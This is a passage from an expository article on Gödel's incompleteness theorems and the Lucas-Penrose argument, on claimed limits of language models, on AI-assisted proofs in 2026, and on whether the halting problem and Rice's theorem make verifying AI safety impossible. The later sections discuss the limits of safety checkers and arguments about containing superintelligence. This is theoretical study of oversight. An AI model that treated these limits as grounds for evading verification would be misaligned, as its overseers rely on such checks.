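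One of Lucas's answers is that logicians have proved some systems consistent by methods from outside those systems, as Gerhard Gentzen did for PA. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas himself notes that the outside methods must be consistent too. It is also unclear how people could check all of their own methods from outside. Another answer is that a mind has to assume its own consistency to think at all. That may be so, but the assumption could still be false.

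Lucas's favourite answer is that the argument is "dialectical". He does not claim to know in advance which systems are consistent. The mechanist vouches for a machine's consistency by offering it as a model of a rational mind, and this allows Lucas to assert G. But the mechanist could give the machine the same assurance. The machine already proves "if F is consistent, then G", so given that F is consistent, it can derive G too. Lucas would object that adding this information produces a different machine. But he also learned something new from the mechanist, and he doesn't conclude that he has become a different mind.

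Krajewski argues that applying Lucas's method systematically leads to either a vicious circle or a contradiction. If Lucas asserts the Gödel sentence of every system people show him, some of his assertions will be false, because some of the systems will be inconsistent and the Gödel sentence of an inconsistent system is false. To avoid this, he has to separate the consistent systems from the inconsistent ones, which no program can do in every case. Assuming that Lucas can do it therefore assumes that he is not a machine, which is what he set out to prove.

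Critics disagree about which mistake Lucas makes. Some think people may be consistent machines without being able to know it, and others think people may be inconsistent machines. Krajewski calls this disagreement disconcerting because it lets Lucas's supporters say the question is still open. He replies that people are either consistent or not, and that Lucas's argument fails in both cases.

### Do we know which system we are?

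In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a different problem, which is that writing down a system's Gödel sentence requires a full specification of the system. If the mind is a formal system, it may be so complicated that nobody will ever obtain that specification. Gödel's theorem therefore implies that either no formal system captures human arithmetic, or one does and people cannot understand its specification.

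Lucas answered that he could get help from other mathematicians and from computers. This would help him construct G, which is mechanical once the specification is available, but it would not establish that the system is consistent. Similarly, the developers of a neural network can print all its weights without learning whether its mathematical statements are consistent.

The same kind of limit seems to apply to Lucas. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sentence that C. H. Whiteley devised in 1962, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, and if he doesn't, he misses a truth that everyone else can see. Nobody concludes that Whiteley has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks. Some speakers can consistently assert sentences that others cannot, and a machine's Gödel sentence may show no more than this about the machine.

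### Penrose's first argument

Penrose revived the debate in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed his case at length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He does not assume that people can recognise the Gödel sentence of every system. His conclusion is more cautious: mathematicians do not establish truths by means of an algorithm that they could know to be sound. To extend this to all algorithms, he argues roughly as follows:

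1. Suppose that a sound formal system F captures the methods by which mathematicians establish truths.
2. F consists of axioms and rules. Mathematicians can see that the axioms are true and the rules valid, because they would not rely on rules they found dubious.
3. So they can know that F is sound, and therefore consistent.
4. So they can know that G, the Gödel sentence of F, is true.
5. F cannot prove G, so F does not capture their methods after all.

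The philosopher David Chalmers accepts the cautious conclusion but not premise 2. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), he observes that the system might be a simulation of a whole brain, which takes in a statement and eventually outputs yes or no. Craig's lemma guarantees that some set of axioms and rules yields the same output. But these rules may be as complicated as the brain itself, and there is no reason to expect anyone to see that they are valid. Mathematicians can trust every step of a proof without being able to analyse the brain processes that lead them to accept it.

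Chalmers adds that people could not discover by introspection which formal system they are. They might discover it with brain scanners, but this would not produce a contradiction, because they would be using information from outside the system. Gödel's theorem limits what the system can prove from its own axioms but does not prevent it from learning about itself from external evidence.

In his reply, Penrose (1996) stresses that he means the methods of the mathematical community, which its members share and can explain to one another. He also doubts that evolution could have produced an unknowable algorithm for mathematics. Such an algorithm would have to deal correctly with questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and these can have made no difference to our remote ancestors' survival. He thinks natural selection favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he holds is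 not computational. A mechanist can agree about the general capacity but hold that it is computational. Penrose himself says he finds the unknowable algorithm far-fetched, not logically impossible, so this part of his argument rests on a judgement about plausibility rather than on Gödel's theorem.

Penrose must also answer Turing's point about mistakes. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, whose error went unnoticed for 11 years. Penrose replies that such errors can be corrected and that he is concerned with what mathematicians can establish in principle, which makes his subject an ideal mathematician. He considers whether real mathematicians might be computational even though the ideal they strive for is not, but objects that this would leave their access to the ideal unexplained. The objection is fair, but the incompleteness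 theorem does not rule out a computational explanation of that access.

### Feferman's corrections

The logician Solomon Feferman found a series of mathematical errors in Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*, which he described in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* (1995). Penrose used the word "sound" in two senses, sometimes meaning that every provable sentence is true and sometimes only that every provable Π₁ sentence is true. He also used ω-consistency where consistency, a weaker property, was enough, and he credited part of Gödel's second theorem to J. Barkley Rosser.

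Penrose also claimed that any consistent system stays consistent when its Gödel sentence, G, is added. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a counterexample. The Gödel sentence of this system implies that the system is consistent, and therefore that PA is, which contradicts the added axiom.

Feferman did not think these errors sank the argument by themselves. Penrose accepted the corrections and replaced ω-consistency with consistency in later printings.

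Feferman's more serious objection is about how people come to know that a system is consistent. Penrose emphasises insight into what the axioms mean, and connects it with Platonism, the view that mathematical objects exist independently of us. But logicians can often prove that F is consistent if some other, more trustworthy system is, without relying on a general notion of truth for F. Feferman adds that most everyday mathematics can be done in fairly weak systems, so trusting it does not require believing in a realm of infinite sets. Penrose replied that his argument needs only Π₁ sentences, and hardly anyone thinks their truth is a matter of convention.

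Feferman finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible. He argues that mathematicians reach proofs through insight and inspiration, not by mechanically searching through every possible derivation. But he writes that Penrose's argument does nothing to strengthen this conviction.

### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a newer argument, which most reviewers overlooked. It does not require anyone to inspect F and see that it is sound. In a simplified version of Chalmers's summary, it runs:

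1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures all of my mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound. On this supposition, F is therefore sound, and so is F′, the system that results from adding the statement "I am F" to F.
3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove this sentence.
5. But I have just derived it from the supposition that I am F, and F′ has all my reasoning and that supposition, so F′ should be able to derive it too.
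6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Chalmers thinks this argument much better than the first, but he locates the error in the claim "I know that I am sound". He shows that this claim leads to a contradiction without any supposition about being a formal system. His proof, which the logician Daryl McCullough suggested and which adapts a result by Martin Löb, concerns a reasoner who can do arithmetic and meets four conditions:

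- Whenever she can assert a statement with certainty, she can also assert that she believes it.
- She knows that if she believes A and believes "if A then C", she believes C.
- She knows that if she believes something, she believes that she believes it.
- She asserts that she does not believe any contradiction.

Gödel's construction yields a sentence S that is equivalent to "I do not believe S". If she believed S, then by the third condition she would believe that she believed S. By the equivalence, she would also believe that she did not, so her beliefs would be contradictory. She can follow this reasoning herself, so she can assert that if her beliefs are consistent, she does not believe S. By the fourth condition, she asserts that they are consistent, and concludes that she does not believe S. But this conclusion is equivalent to S, so she can assert S, and by the first condition she can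 also assert that she believes S, which contradicts her conclusion that she does not.

This proof does not assume that the reasoner is a computer. Chalmers concludes that Penrose blames the wrong premise. People may be sound, but they cannot know it with complete certainty.

Penrose replied that the contradiction arises only because the reasoner may make assertions about anything. He restricted the argument to Π₁ sentences and imagined a believer, B, who asserts every true Π₁ sentence and nothing else. B can privately reflect that all its assertions are true without contradiction, because "B does not assert this sentence" is not a Π₁ sentence, so B never has to say whether it is true. B is not a computer, since no program can produce exactly the true Π₁ sentences.

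The reply shows that a non-computational reasoner could consistently trust its own assertions about Π₁ sentences. The restriction to Π₁ sentences does not protect a program, because anyone who runs the program for long enough will see any sentence it asserts, which makes "this program never asserts this sentence" a Π₁ sentence. A consistent program with enough arithmetic therefore cannot assert its own consistency with certainty. Penrose can take this as the difference between people and programs, but he then needs to show that people, like B, know their own soundness with certainty and do not merely trust it, which Chalmers disputes.

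### Koellner's analysis

Penrose's second argument uses the notions of truth and absolute provability, which means provability by any method open to an idealised mathematician. It applies both to statements that themselves contain these notions, which can lead to paradox, as the sentence "this sentence is not true" shows. Logicians often avoid paradox by dividing truth into levels, so that "true" at one level applies only to sentences from lower levels. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, argues that Penrose needs notions of truth and absolute provability that are not divided into levels. He examines the argument in DTK, a formal theory designed to include both notions.

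Koellner proves that Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK. He also proves that DTK can neither establish nor refute the claim that the mind exceeds every machine, so it does not support mechanism either. These results still hold when he strengthens the principles about absolute provability, and he gives reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would help.

In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro writes that Penrose's argument seems to use an unrestricted notion of truth, which would make its premises inconsistent. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* shows that no consistent theory can express the argument straightforwardly. The paper also constructs a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy yields a sound argument against mechanism, but describes the result as implausible because it depends on a pathological feature.

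### Gödel's own conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorems. He said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about whole numbers, or both.

Suppose that every sentence of arithmetic an idealised human mathematician could ever prove is true. If no program can list exactly these sentences, the mind surpasses every machine. If some program can, they have a Gödel sentence, which is true but not among them. Its negation is false, so it is not among them either. No human could therefore ever prove or disprove the Gödel sentence. A later theorem shows that asking whether such a sentence is true is equivalent to asking whether a particular equation has a solution in whole numbers.

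Lucas asserts that the mind surpasses any machine, but Gödel's theorems establish only that at least one of two things is true: the mind surpasses any machine, or some problems of arithmetic are beyond people even in principle. To reach his conclusion, Lucas would also have to rule out the second, which the theorems do not do. If some problems are beyond people, the mind could be a machine with the same limits.

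Lucas has argued that Gödel rejected the second possibility and so believed that minds are not machines. Gödel did not claim to have proved it. In 1972 he told the logician Hao Wang that nothing proved so far ruled out a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition. People might even discover such a machine by observation, though they could not prove that it was equivalent or that it produced only correct theorems.

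Even the weaker conclusion depends on an idealisation. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), Koellner takes the claim that the mind cannot be mechanised to mean that no idealised machine has the same mathematical output as an idealised human mind. The philosopher David Boyer objected to Lucas in 1983 that real people die after producing a finite number of statements, and a machine could store them all. Lucas answered that what matters is what a living person could still do, not what she has done. But it is hard to say what a person could do with unlimited time and memory and no lapses of attention. George Boolos, who wrote the introduction to Gödel's published lecture, thought it far from obvious what it means to say that someone's mind is a particular machine. Philosophers still disagree about this, and about whether any question of arithmetic is beyond all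 human proof.

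## Incompleteness and the limits claimed for language models

Lucas and Penrose argued that people can see truths that no machine can prove. More recently, writers have argued, without appealing to the human mind, that an LLM is itself a formal system, so some truths must lie beyond it. They were still arguing this in 2026, while language models were proving theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades.

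### Is a language model a formal system?

In a 2026 editorial, The Indian Express asked whether AI could solve every problem in mathematics and suggested that Gödel's theorems might set a limit. It conceded that LLMs rest on probability and statistics rather than formal logic, but said that these are "themselves formal systems".

Mathematicians can set out probability theory as a formal system, with axioms and theorems. Probability theory describes a roulette wheel, but the numbers the wheel produces are not theorems. Similarly, the mathematics that describes how an LLM picks its next token can be formal without making the model's sentences theorems.

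The editorial's argument depends on the premise that an LLM's statements are the theorems of some consistent formal system, but they don't behave that way. Whatever follows from a formal system's theorems is also a theorem, whereas an LLM may accept A, accept "if A then B" and still reject B. An LLM also has no fixed list of axioms, since its weights are numbers, not statements, and rewording a question can change its answer. It makes false statements too, and its replies may contradict one another.

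Gödel's theorem does not apply to a language model even if everything the model might write counts as a theorem. The software usually picks each token at random, and the network gives every token at least a tiny probability. Unless the operator cuts off the unlikely tokens, the model has some chance of writing any short text, including both "PA is consistent" and "PA is inconsistent". These "theorems" contradict each other, and Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems. Counting only the model's most likely answer to each question doesn't help, because only finitely many questions fit into the model's input, so the set of answers is finite. No finite set of sentences is closed under deduction, since A also implies "A and A", "A and A and A", and so on.

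Human mathematics doesn't fit the definition well either. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that David Hilbert described a proof as a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article written strictly this way.

The logician Torkel Franzén collected similar arguments in *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005), including claims that the Bible and the US Constitution must be incomplete. He objected that neither is a formal system. He also stressed that the theorem guarantees gaps only in what a formal system proves about numbers. An AI system that cannot prove some sentence of arithmetic could still answer every question about tax law correctly.

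### The "non-formulable" theorem

In *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, Fabio Buono, an independent researcher, tries to supply the missing premise. He defines a finite syntactic system as a finite collection of symbols, starting expressions and rewriting rules, and argues that LLMs are systems of this kind. He concludes that if such a system is consistent and expressive enough, there is at least one theorem it cannot originate, the one stating that it has limits, but that it could still understand this theorem if someone else supplied it.

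His example has two rules for addition. One turns 0 + x into x, and the other turns s(x) + y into s(x + y), where s(x) is the number after x. If *a* and *b* are unknown constants, neither rule applies to *a* + *b*, so the expression is stuck. The system's expressions are sums, not sentences, so it cannot derive any statement, including the statement that stuck expressions exist.

For more expressive systems, Buono argues that each rule changes only one expression at a time, so no series of steps can reach a conclusion about all the rules together. PA, the standard axioms of arithmetic, is a counterexample. Using Gödel's numbering, PA can prove that every formula in every PA proof has as many opening brackets as closing ones, which is a fact about all its rules. It also proves "if PA is consistent, then G", where G is its Gödel sentence. A program that mechanically lists PA's proofs will therefore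 eventually print this statement of PA's limits.

Buono also claims that a program can decide whether a statement is derivable, because it can list all derivations. Such a program will eventually find a derivation if one exists, but if none exists, it will search forever. For consistent systems with enough arithmetic, no other method works in every case. The argument can be repaired, because Gödel's own proof doesn't need this claim, and Buono mentions that approach as an alternative. But the repaired argument proves only that formal systems meeting Gödel's conditions are incomplete. Applying it to an LLM still requires showing that the LLM is such a system. Even then, as Buono accepts, people modelled in the same way would share the limit.

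### A limit that holds for every program

An LLM is a program, however, and a related theorem covers all programs:

*Any program that lists only true sentences of arithmetic leaves out some true ones.*

Suppose a program listed all the true sentences of arithmetic and no false ones. For any program *p*, arithmetic can express both "program *p* eventually stops" and "program *p* never stops", and one of these is true. One could find out which by running the listing program until one of the two appeared. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. The proof doesn't depend on how the program produces its sentences, so it applies even if the program doesn't deduce them from axioms.

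An LLM on its own does not meet the theorem's hypothesis, because some of the sentences it produces are false. It can come much closer when combined with a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. If an LLM proposes proofs and its operator publishes only those that Lean accepts, every published theorem follows from Lean's axioms. If those axioms are consistent, some truths of arithmetic have no Lean proof, including the statement that the axioms are consistent.

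This limit comes from the axioms, so a more capable LLM would not remove it. A mathematician using the same checker faces it too, and adding an axiom would not remove it for either.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology states the limit in terms of checkers. A checker accepts a statement only if it is true and has a proof that the checker can verify. Vassilev states that for any checker, there is some true statement for which it accepts no proof. He infers only that AI systems have limits "similar to humans", not that they will fail to discover new science.

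Vassilev states a second theorem for real models, which can take in only a limited length of text. There are only finitely many statements up to a given length, so a checker with a complete list of the true ones could verify them all. The list would be too long for anyone to compile, but that is a different problem from incompleteness.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, use Gödel's method without assuming that an AI system is a formal system. Their AI system receives a question and either answers it or abstains, for example by replying "don't know". They define three properties:

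- The system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer, though it may abstain.
- It is *trusted* if some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- It shows *human-level reasoning* if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three. One task they use is judging whether a program always stops. In the simplest case, the AI system A always replies and makes no random choices. They construct a program D that runs A on the question of whether D stops. D runs forever if A replies that it stops, and stops at once if A gives any other reply.

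If A replied that D stops, A would be wrong, so an accurate A never gives this reply. D therefore stops. This reasoning gives anyone who assumes that A is accurate a short proof that D stops, but A can never give that answer. So A is not a human-level system by their definition.

The full proof also covers systems that make random choices or sometimes never reply. Here D receives a program P and a record T of a run of A. D checks whether T is a possible run in which A concluded that P always stops. If it is, D runs P on the pair (P, T) and adds "Not" before the output. Otherwise, D stops. When A is accurate, D always stops, because it runs P only if A has correctly concluded that P always stops.

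To show that A cannot approve D, Panigrahy and Sharan suppose that some run T approves it. If D received itself and T as input, it would have to output "Not" followed by its own output, which is impossible. They state this step for every system A, but it holds only for accurate ones. A system that approves every program also approves D, which then calls itself forever and outputs nothing. The main theorem is unaffected because it assumes that A is accurate.

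Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their goal from that of Lucas and Penrose. They claim only that humans can solve some problems that an accurate and trusted AI system cannot, not that human reasoning exceeds every AI system. They prove similar limits for planning, for finding paths through networks and for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities. They also note that a system could be accurate, trusted and as capable as humans under looser definitions that would still be useful in practice.

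The definition of human-level reasoning is so strict that a system that did better than people on every program except D would still fail it. The person's advantage on D also comes entirely from assuming that A is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan allow this assumption to be based on testing. If it is based on a million tests without an error, the person's conclusion that D stops is no more certain than the evidence from those tests. A second AI system that makes the same assumption can give the same proof.

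A person can also be in A's position. Suppose Alice has to say whether D will stop, and D runs forever if she says yes and stops otherwise. Bob, who assumes that Alice is never wrong, can prove that D stops, but Alice cannot say so without being wrong. Similarly, other people can consistently assert Whiteley's sentence, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", but Lucas cannot.

### A disputed proof of consistency

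A formal system would be easier to trust if it could prove its own consistency, but Gödel's second theorem is usually taken to rule this out. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, accepts the theorem but disputes this reading.

Con(PA), the sentence that PA cannot prove, states that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov points out that PA's axioms also hold in "non-standard" models, which contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. In some of these models, an extra element counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1, although it corresponds to no real proof. He concludes that Con(PA) is stronger than consistency as Hilbert understood it, which concerned only real, finite proofs.

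He therefore replaces Con(PA) with an infinite series of sentences: "0 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. He describes a procedure that constructs a PA proof of any sentence in the series, and he proves within PA that the procedure always works. Given the code of a PA proof, the procedure finds the most complex formula in it and uses a definition of truth that covers formulas up to that complexity. It then shows line by line that every formula in the proof is true, so none can be 0 = 1. PA can define truth up to any fixed level of complexity but not for all levels at once, so these separate proofs do not combine into a proof of Con(PA).

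Artemov himself describes a trivial procedure that passes the same formal test. It checks whether the given number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, then writes out the calculation as a proof if it doesn't, or derives the desired sentence from the contradiction if it does. PA can also prove that this procedure always works, but the procedure gives nobody a reason to believe that PA is consistent. Artemov excludes such procedures by also requiring a genuine informal argument. He replies to critics that the usual reading also needs informal judgement to decide which sentence expresses consistency.

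A defender of the usual reading can answer that Con(PA) has the same form as Goldbach's conjecture, since both state that every number passes a test. Mathematicians do not normally treat the existence of non-standard models as a reason to think Goldbach's conjecture is too strong.

Artemov claims to have refuted the Lucas-Penrose argument and removed a perceived barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. But Lucas's argument was about the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic, which remains unprovable there because Artemov's method adds no new theorems.

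### What AI proved in 2026

Incompleteness has not prevented AI systems from producing notable proofs. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a year of them, beginning in May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The newsletter treats this result as settled. In October, OpenAI released 706 more results at once. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

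In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* specifies that OpenAI's result was for a version with an outside force acting on the fluid. OpenAI wrote the result out in Lean, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports, and anyone can run the code. According to a BBC report relayed in UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, people have not yet verified the Navier-Stokes proof as confidently as the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

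The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. It implies that the prime numbers are spread very evenly. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He published only about 17 million lines of Lean code and admitted he had not yet mastered large parts of the mathematics.

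Lean can confirm that code proves the theorem stated in it, but people still have to check that this theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. In this case, they could compare it with the formal version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which Loeffler and Stoll had already described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The unwire.hk article *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches the library's definition. It also reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

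One day after the announcement, the two communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. They had used several independent checkers, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Lean's axioms may be enough to prove that a checker follows the rules correctly, but by Gödel's second theorem, proving that the rules never lead to a contradiction requires further assumptions. Confidence in the result therefore depends partly on trusting the axioms, as it does for proofs by people.

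By 25 November, researchers at Anthropic had produced two shorter versions, of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked the 76,000-line version and found no errors. He was also writing an explanation for human readers, which had reached 265 pages. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement historic but expected the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. Its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

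The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can understand and share. This is a serious objection to calling the mathematical work finished, but it doesn't bear on incompleteness, because Gödel's theorems concern whether a derivation from the axioms exists, regardless of whether anyone understands it.

### Open problems and independent statements

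The Riemann hypothesis was an open problem, meaning that nobody had found a proof or a disproof. A statement is independent of a set of axioms if those axioms can neither prove nor disprove it. Gödel's theorems guarantee that independent statements exist, but they do not imply that any particular open problem is one of them. The Lean proof shows that standard axioms were always enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis.

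The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel showed in the 1930s that the usual axioms of set theory cannot disprove it if they are consistent, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that, under the same condition, they cannot prove it. So neither an AI system nor a person can settle it from those axioms. A machine can, however, check a proof that the hypothesis is independent of the axioms, as Jesse Han and Floris van Doorn demonstrated in 2020 using the proof assistant Lean.

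Independence is always relative to particular axioms. Goodstein's theorem states that certain sequences of whole numbers, many of which grow enormously at first, all eventually reach zero. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove the theorem, although set theory can. An AI system restricted to PA would therefore never find a proof, while one that used set theory could reproduce a known one.

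For some open problems, a proof of independence would itself provide the answer. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a Π₁ sentence, so if it were false, a long enough calculation would find a counterexample and Peano arithmetic could disprove it. A proof that Peano arithmetic cannot disprove the Riemann hypothesis would therefore show that the hypothesis is true. The same holds for Goldbach's conjecture, but not for the continuum hypothesis, which no calculation with whole numbers could refute.

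## The halting problem and the claim that AI behaviour cannot be verified

People cite Turing's halting theorem, usually together with a later theorem by Henry Gordon Rice, to argue that nobody can verify how an AI system will behave. In 2026 several news outlets presented this as a mathematical proof that safe AI is impossible. The theorems rule out a perfect checker for all programs, but checking whether one particular system is safe doesn't require one.

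### Why no program decides halting

Suppose that a program H solves the halting problem. Given the text of any program and any input for it, H always replies "halts" or "runs forever", and it is always right. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program P as its input:

1. D asks H whether P halts when its input is P's own text.
2. If H replies "halts", D enters an endless loop.
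3. If H replies "runs forever", D stops.

Now run D on its own text. If H replies that D halts on this input, D loops forever. If H replies that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists. (This is diagonalisation, since D does the opposite of what each program does on its own text.)

The argument works only if H always answers "halts" or "doesn't halt". A checker that may also return "don't know" can do so for D without making a mistake.

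### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of recursively enumerable sets and their decision problems*, extended the result from halting to almost every other question about what programs do. Rice wrote about sets of whole numbers, but the theorem has a simple version for programs:

*Take any property that depends only on what a program outputs, if anything, for each input. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.*

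The theorem does not cover "has fewer than 1,000 lines", which concerns a program's text and is easy to check. It does cover "outputs the word *attack* for some input". Suppose that a program S could always tell whether a program has this property. To find out whether P halts on input *i*, one could write a program T that ignores its own input and does the following:

1. T runs P on *i* and discards everything P outputs.
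2. If P halts, T outputs "attack".

T discards P's output because P might otherwise output "attack" itself and then run forever. T therefore outputs "attack" if and only if P halts on *i*, so S could solve the halting problem by examining T without running it. Since no program can solve the halting problem, S cannot exist.

The same construction works for other properties if the second step is changed. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes a version in which the second step is an unsafe action. A perfect safety checker would then also be a perfect halting checker.

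### The news reports of 2026

In September 2026 the news agency RBC-Ukraine, relaying an article from the science site Futura, reported that nobody can create an AI that fully checks another AI and guarantees its safe behaviour in all conditions. A later RBC-Ukraine article claimed that scientists had given up on proving safety mathematically and now used only limited tests. It attributed its findings to a study in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* but gave no title or author. The Russian-language article *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI is mathematically proven") repeated the attribution.

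The "study" is probably Rice's paper, which appeared in that journal in 1953. The RBC-Ukraine article mentions Rice's theorem and the year but doesn't connect them with the journal, so this is an inference. Rice's paper cannot be the source of everything in the article, which also discusses courier routes and a quantum algorithm from 1996.

The September claim is correct if it means that no single AI can give the right verdict on every AI. The same is true of a team of human inspectors who follow a fixed written procedure, because a program could follow it too. But readers are likely to take the claim to mean that no AI system can ever be shown to be safe, which does not follow. That reading reverses the order of "every" and "some", as the popular version of Turing's theorem does.

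Proving that software behaves correctly is an active field called formal verification, so the claim that scientists have given up on proofs is false. The article's example of an obstacle is also weak, because six safety settings with ten options each give a million combinations, which an ordinary laptop could go through quickly if each check were simple. The article adds that real systems have many more settings, but the difficulty there is the amount of computation needed, which is unrelated to Rice's theorem.

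### Proofs about particular programs

A loop that starts at a positive whole number *n* and keeps subtracting 1 until it reaches 0 will halt after *n* steps. This proves that it halts for every positive whole number, even though there are infinitely many of them.

The Collatz loop is almost as short. It halves the number if it is even, replaces it with three times the number plus one if it is odd, and stops at 1. Starting at 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before reaching 1. Starting at 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps. Every starting number anyone has tried leads to 1, but no one has proved that every starting number does. Turing's theorem doesn't explain why this is hard to prove, because it doesn't rule out a proof for any particular program.

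An engineer who needs a guarantee that a program will halt can avoid writing code like the Collatz loop. A simple checker could approve only programs in which every loop counts down from a number fixed in advance. It would never approve a program that runs forever. It would also reject many programs that halt, so it doesn't solve the halting problem, but it would still be useful to someone who can rewrite a rejected program.

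In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems "infallibly, completely, and tractably". The simple checker lacks only completeness. It works quickly and its approvals are always right, but it fails to approve some programs that deserve approval.

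CSER makes the same point with an analogy from mathematics. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER adds that researchers have proved an operating system correct. A well-known example is seL4, a kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet a formal specification. The proof took about 200,000 lines and assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. Rice's theorem does not prevent such guarantees, though they take a lot of work and depend on assumptions.

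### Every five-state machine

Researchers have also determined whether each program halts in a family that nobody designed with proofs in mind, the Turing machines with five states and two symbols. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. For each combination of current state and symbol read, a table specifies what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. With five states and two symbols, the table has ten entries, and there are about 16.7 trillion possible tables.

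The fifth Busy Beaver number is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes before halting when it starts on a tape of all zeros. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that halts after 47,176,870 steps. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof that no other machine that halts takes more steps. A contributor known as mxdys completed the proof in the spring of 2024 using Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

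Leaving out redundant variants reduced the list to 181,385,789 machines. The team wrote programs called deciders, each of which determines whether the machines in a large group halt. Most deciders look for a set of situations that includes the starting point, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never halts. For example, suppose a program starts at 7, keeps adding 2 and stops if it reaches 100. The number is always odd, so the program never stops. Software verification relies on the same idea.

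The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, each of which needed its own proof. One of these machines settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so no one could have found the pattern just by running it.

Anyone can now decide whether a five-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for 47,176,870 steps. If it is still running after that, it will never halt. Experts had not expected this. Tibor Radó, who invented the busy beaver problem, wrote in 1963 that even the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless". Allen Brady solved that case but predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

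Larger machines are much harder to analyse. One six-state machine, Antihydra, halts only if a certain Collatz-like sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A rough probability calculation suggests this almost certainly never happens, but nobody has a proof, and Blanchard and colleagues predict the sixth Busy Beaver number will never be proved. A 25-state machine can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and a 744-state machine halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. A 748-state machine can search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory, so by Gödel's second theorem those axioms cannot prove the value of the 748th Busy Beaver number if they are consistent.

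These examples show that a short program can be extremely hard to analyse, which matters for anyone who has no control over how the programs they must deal with are written. Engineers have partial control over trained neural networks, since they choose the overall design but not the individual weights.

### What it costs to check a neural network

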